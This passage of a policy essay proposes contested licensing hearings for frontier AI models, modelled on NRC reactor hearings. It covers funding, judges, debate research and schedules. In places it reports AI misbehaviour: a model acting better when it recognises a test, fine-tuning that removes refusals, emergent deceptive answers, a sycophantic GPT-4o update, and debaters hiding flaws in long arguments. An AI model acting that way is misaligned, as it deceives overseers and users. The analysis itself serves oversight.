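Ontario was much more generous for a while. Under a 1988 law, a separate panel could order the organisation proposing a project to fund its opponents in advance. Ontario Hydro, the provincial electricity company, then asked for approval of a 25-year plan that included new reactors, and the panel awarded intervenors more than C$20 million. Ontario Hydro withdrew the plan in 1993 after demand for electricity fell short of its forecasts, and the law expired in 1996. Intervenors had enough money to examine the plan's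 assumptions properly, but most of the spending went on the withdrawn plan.

### What an AI challenge might cost

AI challengers would have to pay for heavy use of the product itself, which reactor intervenors rarely need. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. An outside expert who matched that for 90 working days would spend $216,000.

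The experts would also cost more. In its estimate, the NRC assumes that engineers do half of the petitioner's work, or 975 hours, at about $160 an hour. If AI specialists charged $500 an hour for the same hours, this work would cost $487,500 instead of about $156,000.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average petitioner's costs in a reactor case | 1,950 hours × $296 | $577,200 |
| Extra cost of AI specialists | 975 hours × $340 | $331,500 |
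| Use of AI models | 90 days × $2,400 | $216,000 |
| Total | | $1,124,700 |

This is only a rough guide because the cost would depend heavily on the contention. The specific objection to GPT-6.2 Astra might need no new tests if OpenAI had to disclose the relevant results. If the challenger had to run 2,000 simulated office tasks at $5 each, using the model would cost $10,000. Trying to prove that a determined attacker could get past a model's biological safeguards might take months and cost far more than the amounts in the table.

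METR's November assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. That is more than half of what the NRC expects a petitioner to spend on an entire case. METR had Anthropic's cooperation throughout, whereas an opponent would also need time to argue about documents.

### Finding experts who can afford to testify

Funding for experts will not help much if no suitable expert is willing to accept it. A hydrologist who testifies against a reactor can go back to working for cities, farmers and insurers. Frontier AI has only a few large employers, and many independent evaluators depend on those same companies for access to unreleased models. The second challenger to GPT-6.2 Astra cited an experiment on test awareness that OpenAI conducted jointly with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Researchers at Apollo might hesitate to testify against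 the company that made their study possible.

Former employees know the most, but a contract may discourage them from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. An AI law should make such promises unenforceable against anyone who testifies to the regulator.

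It should also forbid developers to cut off an evaluator's access because a member of its staff has testified. The reason would be difficult to prove, since a developer can always say it preferred another evaluator. Scientists whose pay and access don't depend on developers would be a more reliable source of witnesses. Researchers at government laboratories were able to voice doubts in the 1972 hearing on emergency cooling, and an AI regulator could similarly let challengers call its own technical staff or those of a public testing institute.

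### Four ways to fund a challenge

The simplest source of money is a levy on developers. Ten challenges a year, at the price in the table, would cost about $11 million. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would cost a company $50,000 at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, and $1 million at revenue of $10 billion. Every developer would pay whether or not anyone challenged its models, so none could save money by discouraging a particular challenge.

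A levy doesn't settle who gets the money, and whoever decides can favour friendly critics. After Congress let the US Federal Trade Commission pay people to take part in making consumer protection rules in 1975, business critics complained that most of the money went to groups that agreed with the agency's staff. An AI regulator would instead be tempted to fund groups whose objections it could easily answer. Ontario's approach reduces that temptation by having a panel separate from the people who decide the case award the money. The panel should also publish its reasons when it turns down an applicant.

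Payment by results gives the funder less discretion and deters weak challenges, but it would be harsh on challengers given what AI cases cost. A group with an even chance of being paid would lose about $560,000 per case on average, unless awards were twice its costs. The test of a useful contribution would also have to count fixes made before a ruling. Otherwise a developer could accept an objection and repair the fault, and the challenger who found it would not be paid.

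A standing public advocate would avoid the need to raise money for each case. California has both a compensation programme and a Public Advocates Office, whose permanent staff argue for customers in utility cases. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, proposed a similar Office of Hearing Counsel for the NRC. The office, which was never created, would have stayed out of the NRC staff's informal negotiations and made sure that hearings dealt with the vital safety issues.

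An AI advocate could hire specialists on long contracts and apply what it learned from one model to the next, which a group formed to fight a single release cannot do. But the governor appoints the head of California's office, and a president who wanted faster AI development could choose a federal advocate who rarely objected. An advocate should therefore work alongside outside challengers, who can raise issues the advocate ignores.

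Free access to the model would cover about a fifth of the cost in the table, and it would cost the developer less than the list price. Existing arrangements are far too small for a contested case. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers, for example, has offered up to $1,000 in credits, less than its own median researcher uses in half a day. Testers also risk losing their accounts, because attempts to break a safeguard look like misuse. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who do such research in good faith. In a contested case, the regulator could require this promise, and could hold the account itself so that the developer did not learn the challenger's argument from the challenger's test questions.

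#### Keeping out weak challenges

Advance funding will attract some people who would not otherwise have objected, and some of their objections will be poor. The contention test already screens for quality, but it comes after a challenger has paid an expert to help write the petition. If funding began only once a board admitted a contention, groups without savings still could not file one.

The regulator could fund a challenge in two stages. A small grant, perhaps $50,000 or enough for 100 hours of an AI specialist's time, would help a qualified group find out whether it had a case. The panel would release the rest only if the board admitted a contention, and only for work on that contention. Groups with the same objection would share one grant and one set of tests. A group would have to repay the money if it misled the panel, but not if it made a serious argument and lost, because paying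 only for correct predictions of danger would leave the most uncertain risks unexamined.

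## Who would judge, and what they could order

Even with money and good experts, a challenger needs judges who can understand the evidence and have the power to act on it. In 1962, Congress decided that a single hearing examiner with legal training was not the best judge of reactor cases, so it let the Atomic Energy Commission use boards that included technical experts instead.

### The licensing board

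Section 191 of the Atomic Energy Act provides for three-member boards. One member must be qualified to conduct hearings, and the other two must have technical or other expertise that suits the issues. The Commission can appoint members from its own staff, other federal agencies or private life.

Licensing board members come from a standing panel of lawyers, engineers, physicists, chemists, economists and environmental specialists. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, the agency's collected decisions, lists 19 panel members for the first half of 2025, only nine of them full-time. Part-time appointments let the agency call on specialists, such as university professors, for the few cases that need them.

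A good lawyer can tell when a witness is avoiding a question, but a technical judge can also tell when the answer is wrong or when the experts on both sides share a doubtful assumption.

A case in Utah shows technical judges at work. Private Fuel Storage, a group of electricity companies, wanted to keep used reactor fuel in Skull Valley, under airspace that F-16 fighters crossed thousands of times a year. The project had to deal with any accident more likely than one in a million per year. In 2003 the board put the chance of a crash into the site at about four in a million per year and refused to approve the project on that evidence. The company then argued that most crashes would not break open a storage cask. Two of the three judges accepted this in 2005. The third, the nuclear engineer Peter Lam, dissented because he was not satisfied with the margin for error. The Commission authorised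 the licence that year, but the company never built the storage site.

Lam's dissent did not stop the project, but the Commission and the public learned from it that an engineer who had heard all the evidence still had doubts. Such disagreement can easily stay hidden in a regulator's internal review.

Technical judges are limited in how they can use their expertise. In January 2025 a board considered a petition from Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, which feared the failure of a dam upstream of the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The board found that both groups had standing but rejected all three of their contentions. Under the precedents it cited in the NRC volume, a board may not supply support that a petitioner left out, even if the judges know where to find it. Boards also need the Commission's approval to examine a serious safety problem that no party has raised.

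Those limits keep judges from becoming advocates, but they waste some of the expertise that justifies having technical judges. An AI board that notices a flaw in a safety case should be able to raise it with the developer without asking permission. The board could then give both sides time to respond, so that neither loses on a point it had no chance to argue.

### How independent the judges are

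The NRC staff take part in hearings as a party, so staff members working on a case may not discuss the disputed issues privately with the judges on the board. But those judges work for the NRC, and the commissioners can overrule them. From 1969, a separate appeal board was the first to review most licensing decisions. The Commission voted to abolish that system in 1990, and since 1991 the commissioners have chosen which rulings to review.

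Boards have sometimes ruled against the government of the day. In 2010 the Department of Energy tried to withdraw its application for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a project President Obama opposed. A licensing board refused, ruling that Congress had not given the department that choice. The commissioners took more than a year to respond and then split two to two, which left the ruling in place. But they also told the board to wind up its work because the money was running out, and the case stopped.

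The commissioners have become more vulnerable to dismissal by the president since then. By statute, the president can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Christopher Hanson's service ended on 13 June 2025, and he said President Trump had dismissed him without cause. Three weeks earlier, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court had let the president keep dismissed members of two employment agencies out of office while they challenged their removal. The Court later heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, on whether Congress can protect members of such commissions from dismissal.

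In February 2025, Trump had also ordered employees of independent agencies to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law when speaking for the United States. It is unclear whether the order covers a licensing board's ruling in a dispute between parties. Political pressure is more likely to come through the commissioners, because one who fears dismissal may be more willing to reverse a board that has stopped a project the president wants. Hanson's removal shows that a law limiting removal may not keep a commissioner in office, but it is not evidence that any commissioner has reversed a board for fear of dismissal.

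Congress could make an AI board's decisions final only if the Senate confirmed the board's judges. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an official whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms must be able to review the decisions of judges inside the Patent Office. An AI board whose judges were not confirmed would need a similar official to review its decisions.

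Congress could still make interference harder to hide by giving the judges fixed terms, having them assigned to cases by lot within each speciality, and requiring anyone who reversed them to publish reasons based on the hearing record. Anthropic's draft bill instead left the decision to a federal court. Federal judges have life tenure, which protects them far better than any agency rule could, but few could spot a flawed test of an AI model. A court can appoint its own technical experts, or a law could have a technical board find the facts and a court decide whether to stop the model.

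### How a board tests evidence

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission believed that reactor hearings should resemble trials. It thought sworn testimony and cross-examination would settle complex safety questions better and help the public trust the result. A 1961 study, which the NRC cited in the Federal Register, concluded that formal hearings had developed partly in response to suspicion that an agency promoting nuclear power might be lax about safety.

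Section 189a requires "a hearing" without saying what kind. By 2004 the NRC had changed its mind and concluded that a less formal hearing would satisfy the law in nearly every case. Uranium enrichment is an exception because Congress specifically required a formal hearing for it, which is why the GE-Hitachi plant had stricter procedures. The NRC wanted the presiding judge to act as a technical fact finder who controlled how the record developed after the parties' first submissions.

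In an ordinary case, the board questions the witnesses. It keeps the parties' suggested questions confidential until it has used them or decided the case, so witnesses cannot rehearse their answers. It can ignore a suggested question, reword it or ask a better one.

A party needs the board's permission to cross-examine. In reactor cases, full trial procedures are available only for contentions that depend on whether an eyewitness to a past event is credible, or on someone's motive or intent. Citizens' groups challenged the new rules, and a federal appeals court in Boston upheld them in December 2004. The NRC had assured the court that boards would allow cross-examination whenever a party needed it for full disclosure of the facts. The court warned that its approval would not protect the agency if it departed from that assurance.

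The distinction between technical disputes and disputes about honesty would work well for AI. If two experts disagree about whether a simulated office resembles a real one, a technical judge can usually learn more by asking both to explain than a lawyer can by cross-examining them. But if an engineer says that managers ignored a warning before a release, and the managers deny receiving it, knowing about machine learning doesn't help the judges decide whom to believe. The challenger should then be able to cross-examine the witnesses.

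Even in purely technical disputes, the board may miss an evasive answer that the challenger's expert, who may have spent months on one test, would notice. Australian courts often have opposing experts testify together and question each other under the judge's supervision. An AI board could do the same with little extra effort, although it would need a live session, which is no longer the NRC's default.

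### Advice from experts who hear no parties

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards only advises the Commission and does not decide cases. The Committee does not have to wait for an objection, so it can find problems that no intervenor has thought of. But a member of the public who speaks at its meetings has no right to see documents, get an answer or appeal.

The NRC announced a narrower role for the committee on 12 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will focus on safety-significant issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change.

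Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, describes the rule for investors. The committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85. Emergency planning and physical security will be outside its remit. It will also need the Commission's approval to start its own generic studies. The comment period runs until 17 December, and the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant adverse comments force the agency to withdraw it.

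Gayed calls the committee a bottleneck for renewals, but the estimates he quotes barely support this. Ending the automatic reviews saves 87.5 hours per renewal, or about 7,400 hours for all 85. Dropping the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research saves 73,100 hours, nearly ten times as much. Waiting for the committee's meetings may still have delayed renewals, but a count of hours would not show that delay.

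Concentrating on new technology is a sensible use of a small group of experts, but it assumes that familiar technology needs less attention. The inquiry into the Nimrod fire found that a similar assumption about an old aircraft had helped to hide a fatal fault. For AI, the loss of self-initiated studies is the more worrying change, because an advisory committee is most useful when it can raise a question the regulator would prefer to leave alone. The EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office an alert on its own initiative, and an American equivalent would need the same freedom.

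### What a board could order

A licensing board can refuse to authorise a licence, as one did in the first Byron ruling. It can also approve a licence with conditions or require more work before deciding. A higher body can send a decision back to the board, as the appeal board did at Byron. Stopping a plant that already has a licence is mainly up to the Commission and the NRC staff, who can issue an order that takes effect at once.

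An approval normally takes effect immediately. To delay it during an appeal, an intervenor who loses must ask for a stay. The NRC considers whether the intervenor is likely to win, whether the intervenor would suffer irreparable harm without one, how a stay would affect the other parties and what the public interest requires.

The same orders would have very different effects on an AI model, depending on what the developer was about to do with it.

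| Stage | Refuse | Add conditions | Require more work first | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The run cannot start | Cap the computing power; test saved versions along the way | Training waits at a saved version | The chips stop, but saved versions survive |
| Internal use | Employees and AI agents cannot use the model for ordinary work | Keep it away from certain systems; monitor its actions | The model stays in a sealed test environment | The developer shuts down every running copy |
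| Public offer | The service does not launch | Start with vetted customers; keep certain filters on | Customers keep using the older model | The developer switches the service off |
| Open weights | Nobody outside gets the file | Remove dangerous abilities before publication | Publication waits | Copies already downloaded keep working |

Developers save copies of a model during training, so if a board halts the training and is later satisfied, they can resume from the last copy. They lose time and pay for idle computers, but a half-trained model does not deteriorate the way a half-built reactor does. A board could therefore order a short pause on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent refusal.

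Internal use is harder to police because outsiders cannot see whether the developer has complied. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. An AI regulator could give that job to the evaluators Amodei wants to embed in each company. They would have to check the main system and also look for separate copies that agents or employees had started.

Suddenly shutting down a model that is already publicly available could cause harm, because hospitals, software companies and other customers may have built their work around it. The board would often do better to impose a condition on its use. If the objection concerned biological weapons, for example, the board could require the developer to block that subject for everyone except verified researchers and leave the rest of the service running.

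The most useful order on the GPT-6.2 Astra objection would require more work from OpenAI. A board could postpone its decision on the release and give the company two weeks to make the missing comparison. This would let the board act on the objection without banning the model.

None of this works once a model's weights have been published, because anyone can copy the file and train the safeguards away. The NRC's practice of letting approvals take effect immediately would be a serious mistake here, since a successful appeal would come too late to change anything. An AI law should automatically postpone publication until the deadline for an appeal has passed, or until a court has at least ruled on a stay. A board could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for several months before publication, while the developer can still fix weaknesses that users find.

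### Whether enough qualified judges exist

A board of AI experts would add little if experts could not tell a strong safety argument from a weak one. Nobody appears to have measured how well they judge complete safety cases. The closest evidence comes from experiments on a related task, comparing research proposals.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field, and had an AI model write 135 proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

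The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. The best AI model chose the human expert's preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts and 50% for guessing. This result weakens the case for replacing the board with an AI model.

The human results matter more for a hearing, and 77% overstates how often the researchers agreed. Baig and colleagues kept only the easy cases, pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. When the researchers first scored proposals answering the same question, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

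Discussion by itself did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards. But among judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, and it reached 83% when the scores also differed by at least two points. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion involved strong confidence, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. They suggest that these experts disagreed about most proposals but had some idea of which of their own judgements to trust.

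Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 32% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, both researchers had found it confusing, or one did not know about relevant earlier work. A hearing is good at correcting such mistakes. In another 44%, the researchers disagreed about how AI systems would behave or how well a technique would work, or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. More argument may clarify these differences without removing them.

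A second experiment found even less agreement. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared an AI model's proposals with proposals based on published papers, choosing one or calling it a tie. All three gave the same answer for only 5 to 12% of the pairs, depending on the quality they were judging. Random choices would all match about 11% of the time. However, the choice was unusually hard because the two sets of proposals were about equally good overall.

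A licensing board would have a better chance than these raters, who spent about ten minutes on each proposal in *TASTE*, including the discussion. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time for a considered opinion. A board would have weeks and could question witnesses. It would also decide a narrower question, whether a test result supports a particular claim, which is easier to settle than whether a research project is worth doing.

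Still, the results are a reason not to ask boards broad questions about whether a model is "safe". They also suggest a rule under which each judge would write down a provisional view and a level of confidence before discussing the case with the others, and the published decision would report both. Readers could then distinguish a release that two judges supported with little confidence from one that all three were sure about.

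Finding judges without a conflict of interest may be harder than finding competent ones, for the same reasons that independent expert witnesses are scarce. But a board does not need three specialists in training language models. A dispute about biological safeguards might need a virologist and a computer security expert, and one about test awareness might need a statistician. People in those fields can earn a living outside the AI industry, and part-time positions like those on the NRC's panel would suit them.

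### Whether opposing argument helps a judge

If judges come from neighbouring fields, they will know less about a model than the people who built it. The case for a contested hearing then depends on whether listening to two informed opponents argue helps a less informed judge find the truth.

#### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. Scientists on each side of a public controversy would present their evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They would publish their findings on the disputed facts and leave policy decisions to elected politicians.

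In 1976, a presidential advisory group planned a trial run of the science court, and Gerald Ford's administration and Jimmy Carter both supported the idea. The federal government never held one. The best-known attempt came in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line that they feared would harm their health. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed and why it had to cross their land, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

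Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin had predicted this kind of trouble, arguing that many technical disputes are really about values and power. An AI science court would face the same difficulty with people who object to building such systems at all. We can learn little from the original science court's failure about whether opposing argument improves judgement, because nobody ran the experiment. The failure mainly shows that people will not take part in a procedure that leaves out what they care about and cannot decide anything. A licensing board does have the power to decide, because a company needs its approval.

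#### Experiments with debate

AI researchers have since tested opposing argument directly. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by judging debates between two systems. They hoped exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that people answering hard questions about a text did no better after reading one short argument for each of two answers. Longer exchanges worked better in a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which human judges answered questions about stories they could not read in full. In some rounds, two people who had read the story argued for different answers and quoted passages from it. In others, a single reader argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate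 and 74% of the time after hearing one reader, so adding an opponent removed more than a third of the errors.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI models as the debaters. Human judges were 88% accurate with a debate and 60% accurate without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. It beat having no adviser most clearly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked; otherwise the results were mixed.

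In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they often had strong prior beliefs. They were about 10% more accurate after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after one system advised them.

A reviewer who reads only the developer's safety case is much like the judge with one adviser, so these experiments support having that reviewer also hear from an opponent. The benefit could be smaller in a real hearing, because the single advisers were wrong half the time by design, while most safety cases may be sound. The opponents in the story experiments had also read the same text, and a judge could check that quotations were genuine. A challenger who has seen only a redacted report cannot quote the passage that would expose a mistake.

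Debate has another weakness in long technical arguments. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater made an argument with so many steps that the honest opponent, who knew it was wrong, could not find the faulty one. A safety case can have hundreds of steps. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that would avoid the problem under certain assumptions, but their result is a mathematical proof about idealised debaters, not a trial with people.

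A board could reduce the problem by requiring the developer to divide its argument into steps that another expert can check separately. Because the developer would bear the burden of proof, the board would treat any essential step that could not be checked this way as unproven, even if the challenger had not found a mistake in it.

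## Whether hearings can keep pace with new models

Even able judges with strong powers would achieve little if they ruled on each model after its developer had replaced it. The NRC has had a milder version of this problem, because Congress and the president both want licences sooner than its hearings used to allow. The rule the NRC published on 3 November 2026 shows how fast a government determined to speed up contested hearings expects them to go.

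### The new schedule for reactor hearings

The rule implements a statute and an executive order. NEI Magazine reports that the ADVANCE Act of July 2024 requires the NRC to finish public licensing hearings within two years of docketing an application. That deadline applies to reactors of a familiar design at sites that have, or once had, a reactor. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year on a licence renewal. The NRC said in March 2026 that faster hearings would let it meet those deadlines even when someone contests an application.

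The rule sorts cases into three tracks. Standard cases are the most complex, such as a new reactor whose design the NRC has not already approved. Focused cases include most licence renewals and most changes a company requests to its own licence. Expedited cases include small power increases, such as when new instruments measure a plant's output more precisely and let it run slightly closer to its limit. Every hearing notice must state a target date for completing the case. Gayed puts the targets at 262 days after the notice for Standard cases, 217 for Focused cases and 147 to 162 for Expedited ones.

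In the first two tracks, the deadlines Gayed lists add up exactly to these totals if the company and the staff still have 25 days to answer a petition and the petitioner still has seven days to reply.

| Step | Standard | Focused | Expedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a hearing | 60 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| Company and staff answer | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Petitioner replies | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Board rules on the request | 35 | 30 | about 30 |
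| Hearing and board's decision | 135 | 110 | about 55 to 70 |
| Total | 262 | 217 | 147 to 162 |

The totals leave out appeals, which probably explains why Gayed also expects most full proceedings to last 11 to 13.5 months. A losing party has 20 days to ask the Commission for review. Boards can extend their own deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances".

Most of the time saved comes from starting hearings earlier. Once a board admits a contention, the hearing must begin immediately unless a party plans to seek dismissal or summary disposition, or the NRC staff cannot yet take a position. The exception for the staff could eliminate much of the time saved in the hardest cases, because the staff may need many months to form a view of an unfamiliar design.

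The NRC also wanted to limit late contentions. Under its March proposal, each notice would have set a date for closing the record. PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut* explains that a contention filed after that date would have had to meet the NRC's standards for reopening a closed case. Those standards require a challenger to raise the issue promptly and show that it is significant and would probably change the result. Neither Gayed nor Newsroom America mentions the closing date in describing the final rule.

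A closing date for challenges would be fair to a challenger who had held back evidence, but hard on someone contesting an AI model, because people often find ways around a model's safeguards only after using it for some weeks. An AI regulator that set a closing date should count it from the day challengers get access to the model.

Nobody knows yet whether the NRC can keep to its schedule. The rule applies to notices issued from 3 December 2026, so the earliest possible target date is 29 April 2027. The agency's hearings overran its previous model schedule, even though that schedule allowed more time.

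### Four models in seven weeks

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At that rate, Google DeepMind would release about 12 models during the shortest NRC track and about 21 during the longest.

The real numbers would probably be lower. Those seven weeks were busy and may not be typical. If the first and last releases came at the start and end of that period, the average gap was 16 days, which lowers the estimates to 9 and 16 models. Two of the four models, Carbon and Neon, were versions of Gemini 4, and a board might hear much the same evidence about both. But even a developer that released one model every three months would release two more during a Standard case about the first.

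Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not leave time for a hearing either. On the Standard track, a 60-day wait would end on the last day for requesting a hearing, and a 90-day wait would end two days before the petitioner's reply was due. On the Expedited track, the board would not decide whether to hold a hearing until about day 92.

An AI regulator could set much shorter deadlines if it prepared for cases in advance. A reactor's neighbours may need most of their 60 days to find an expert, but an accredited group that already had cleared specialists and a small grant might need only 14 days to request a hearing. If the developer then had seven days to answer, the challenger three to reply, and the board seven to rule on the request and 30 to hear and decide the case, the whole proceeding would take 61 days.

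In thirty days, a hearing could decide a narrow contention, such as whether GPT-6.2 Astra behaves better when it recognises a test, but finding out whether a determined attacker could get past a model's biological safeguards would take longer. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

The regulator could gain time by starting earlier. A developer knows months ahead that it will train a new model and could publish its testing plan then. Pillsbury reports that the NRC's March proposal allowed for up to two evidentiary hearings in a single case. An AI board could hold one hearing on the plan during training and a short one on the results. The developer would learn about a badly designed test while the test was still easy to replace.

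A ruling that comes too late for one model can still be useful for the next. If a board finds that a test doesn't support a developer's claim, and the developer relies on the same test for the successor, the finding should apply to the successor too unless the developer shows a relevant difference. Challengers would then not have to win the same argument again for each new model.

### Whether AI tools could shorten a case

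Much of the work in a hearing is reading long documents and writing arguments about them, which AI models do quickly. In a 2025 trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, law students did six legal tasks with or without AI help. On most of the tasks, those who used OpenAI's o1-preview model were 34% to 140% more productive, measured by the quality of their work per minute. The model also invented some facts and sources. Current models are far more capable, but the trial's short exercises are a limited guide to a case that lasts months.

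The parties' opening papers take up 92 of the 262 days on the Standard track. If AI tools halved that time, the case would still take 216 days, and a developer working at DeepMind's autumn pace would release about 18 models during the case instead of 21. Halving every step, including the judges' work, would leave 131 days and about 11 models. Some steps would be hard to halve, because people still have to argue about access to secret evidence and judges need time to think about what they have heard, particularly since AI models are not yet as good as experts at judging safety research proposals.

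AI tools could help a small challenger more than a large company, because they can do some of the work of staff the challenger cannot afford. But the developer can use its strongest unreleased model and pays only the cost of running it, while the challenger pays the list price for a public one. A challenger that prepared its case on the developer's service would also have to trust the developer not to read the drafts, and trust the model to criticise its maker as readily as it would anyone else.

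If petitions were cheaper to draft, challengers would probably also file more of them. A board that received 200 well-written contentions on one model would need longer to screen them, even if most repeated one another. The regulator could limit each challenger to five contentions, which would also force challengers to prioritize their concerns.

The tools that could speed up hearings also speed up AI development. If they make hearings twice as fast and releases twice as frequent, just as many new models will come out during each hearing as before.

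### How the NRC avoids a hearing on every change

Nuclear plants also change constantly, and the NRC could not hold a hearing on every new pump, so it has developed several ways to avoid one. Some details may change soon. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the agency's reactor licensing rules.

#### Approving a design once

A reactor manufacturer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design. The agency publishes the design as a proposed rule and takes public comments. After it adopts the rule, any company can use the design, and licensing boards will generally not hear objections to it. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 this way in 2006 and a revised version in 2011, so hearings on individual AP1000 plants could concentrate on the site and the company. The design still changed after certification, and the two AP1000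 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia needed well over 100 licence amendments.

In October 2026 the NRC also made it easier to reuse evidence. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies may now support an application with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. They must identify any differences from those reactors in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC presents the earlier government authorisation as an additional way to show that a design is safe, but the company must still meet every licensing requirement.

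One approval could cover far more copies of an AI model than of a reactor, because every copy of a model's weights is identical, while no two plants are built in exactly the same way. But a successor model is harder to assess than a modified reactor. An engineer can calculate how a thicker pipe will affect the pressure in a cooling system, whereas a developer can list every difference between two training runs and still be unable to calculate how the second model will behave.

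The October rule is nonetheless a good template for safety cases. A developer could reuse the safety case for its previous model, list what had changed, and repeat every test whose result the changes might affect. If it could not tell which tests to repeat, it would have to repeat them all, which is much cheaper for a model than for a reactor.

#### Settling a question for every case

A general rule can keep an issue out of individual hearings, as the NRC's generic environmental findings do for licence renewals, but every licence then depends on that rule.

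In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down a general NRC rule that let the agency assume in each case that used fuel would remain safe in storage until a disposal site was available. The NRC stopped issuing the licences that depended on the rule and took about two years to replace it. If a court struck down a general rule on testing AI models for biological risks, the regulator might have to choose between freezing every release and allowing releases without a valid test. An AI law should therefore specify in advance what applies if a court strikes down a rule, for instance that the previous test stays in force for six months.

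General rules also take time to write. The hearing rule went from proposal to publication in eight months and drew 33 comment submissions. The rule on demonstration reactors took a little under seven months and drew 136. A presidential order backed both rules, so those times are probably close to the fastest an American agency can manage with full public comment. An AI regulator would need the power to issue a temporary rule at once and take comments afterwards.

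#### Changes that need no approval

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets a plant's owner make many changes without asking the NRC first. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical limits in the licence or fail any of eight tests. Four tests check whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or severity of accidents or equipment failures covered by the plant's safety analysis. Two check whether it could cause a new type of accident or make equipment fail with a new result. The other two concern the calculation methods behind the safety analysis and the limits that protect the barriers around the fuel.

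The owner applies the tests itself, keeps a record and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors can check the reasoning, but outsiders receive no advance notice and have no right to a hearing.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear at the San Onofre plant in southern California. Between 2009 and 2011 Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators and decided under section 50.59 that most of the change did not need approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked a small amount of radioactive steam, though nobody was hurt. Inspectors found unexpected wear in more than 3,000 tubes across the two reactors. The tubes had worn because the manufacturer's computer model wrongly predicted the flow of steam around them.

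The campaign group Friends of the Earth argued that the plan to restart one reactor was a licence amendment and therefore required a chance for a hearing. A licensing board agreed in May 2013. Edison closed the plant permanently the following month, and the Commission later cancelled the ruling because there was nothing left to decide. Edison had judged its own change to be minor, and nobody outside Edison and the NRC could dispute that until the equipment had failed. An earlier hearing might well have missed the error in the computer model, however.

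AI developers would need a rule like section 50.59, since a company shouldn't have to wait 61 days to repair a security flaw. The developer could make a change on its own unless it gave the model new tools or access, weakened a safeguard on which the safety case relied, or used up the case's margin for improvement. To apply these tests honestly, the developer would have to know which changes are small.

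#### Small changes with large effects

A developer often doesn't know how a change to a model will affect its safety. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, and the model largely stopped refusing dangerous requests. Extra training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though by less. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to about a fifth of selected questions unrelated to code.

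Developers have caused similar surprises by accident. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, though a few expert testers had felt something was slightly wrong. The company began to reverse the update within four days. That July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the surrounding software, made without retraining the model, that had fed Grok extra instructions for 16 hours.

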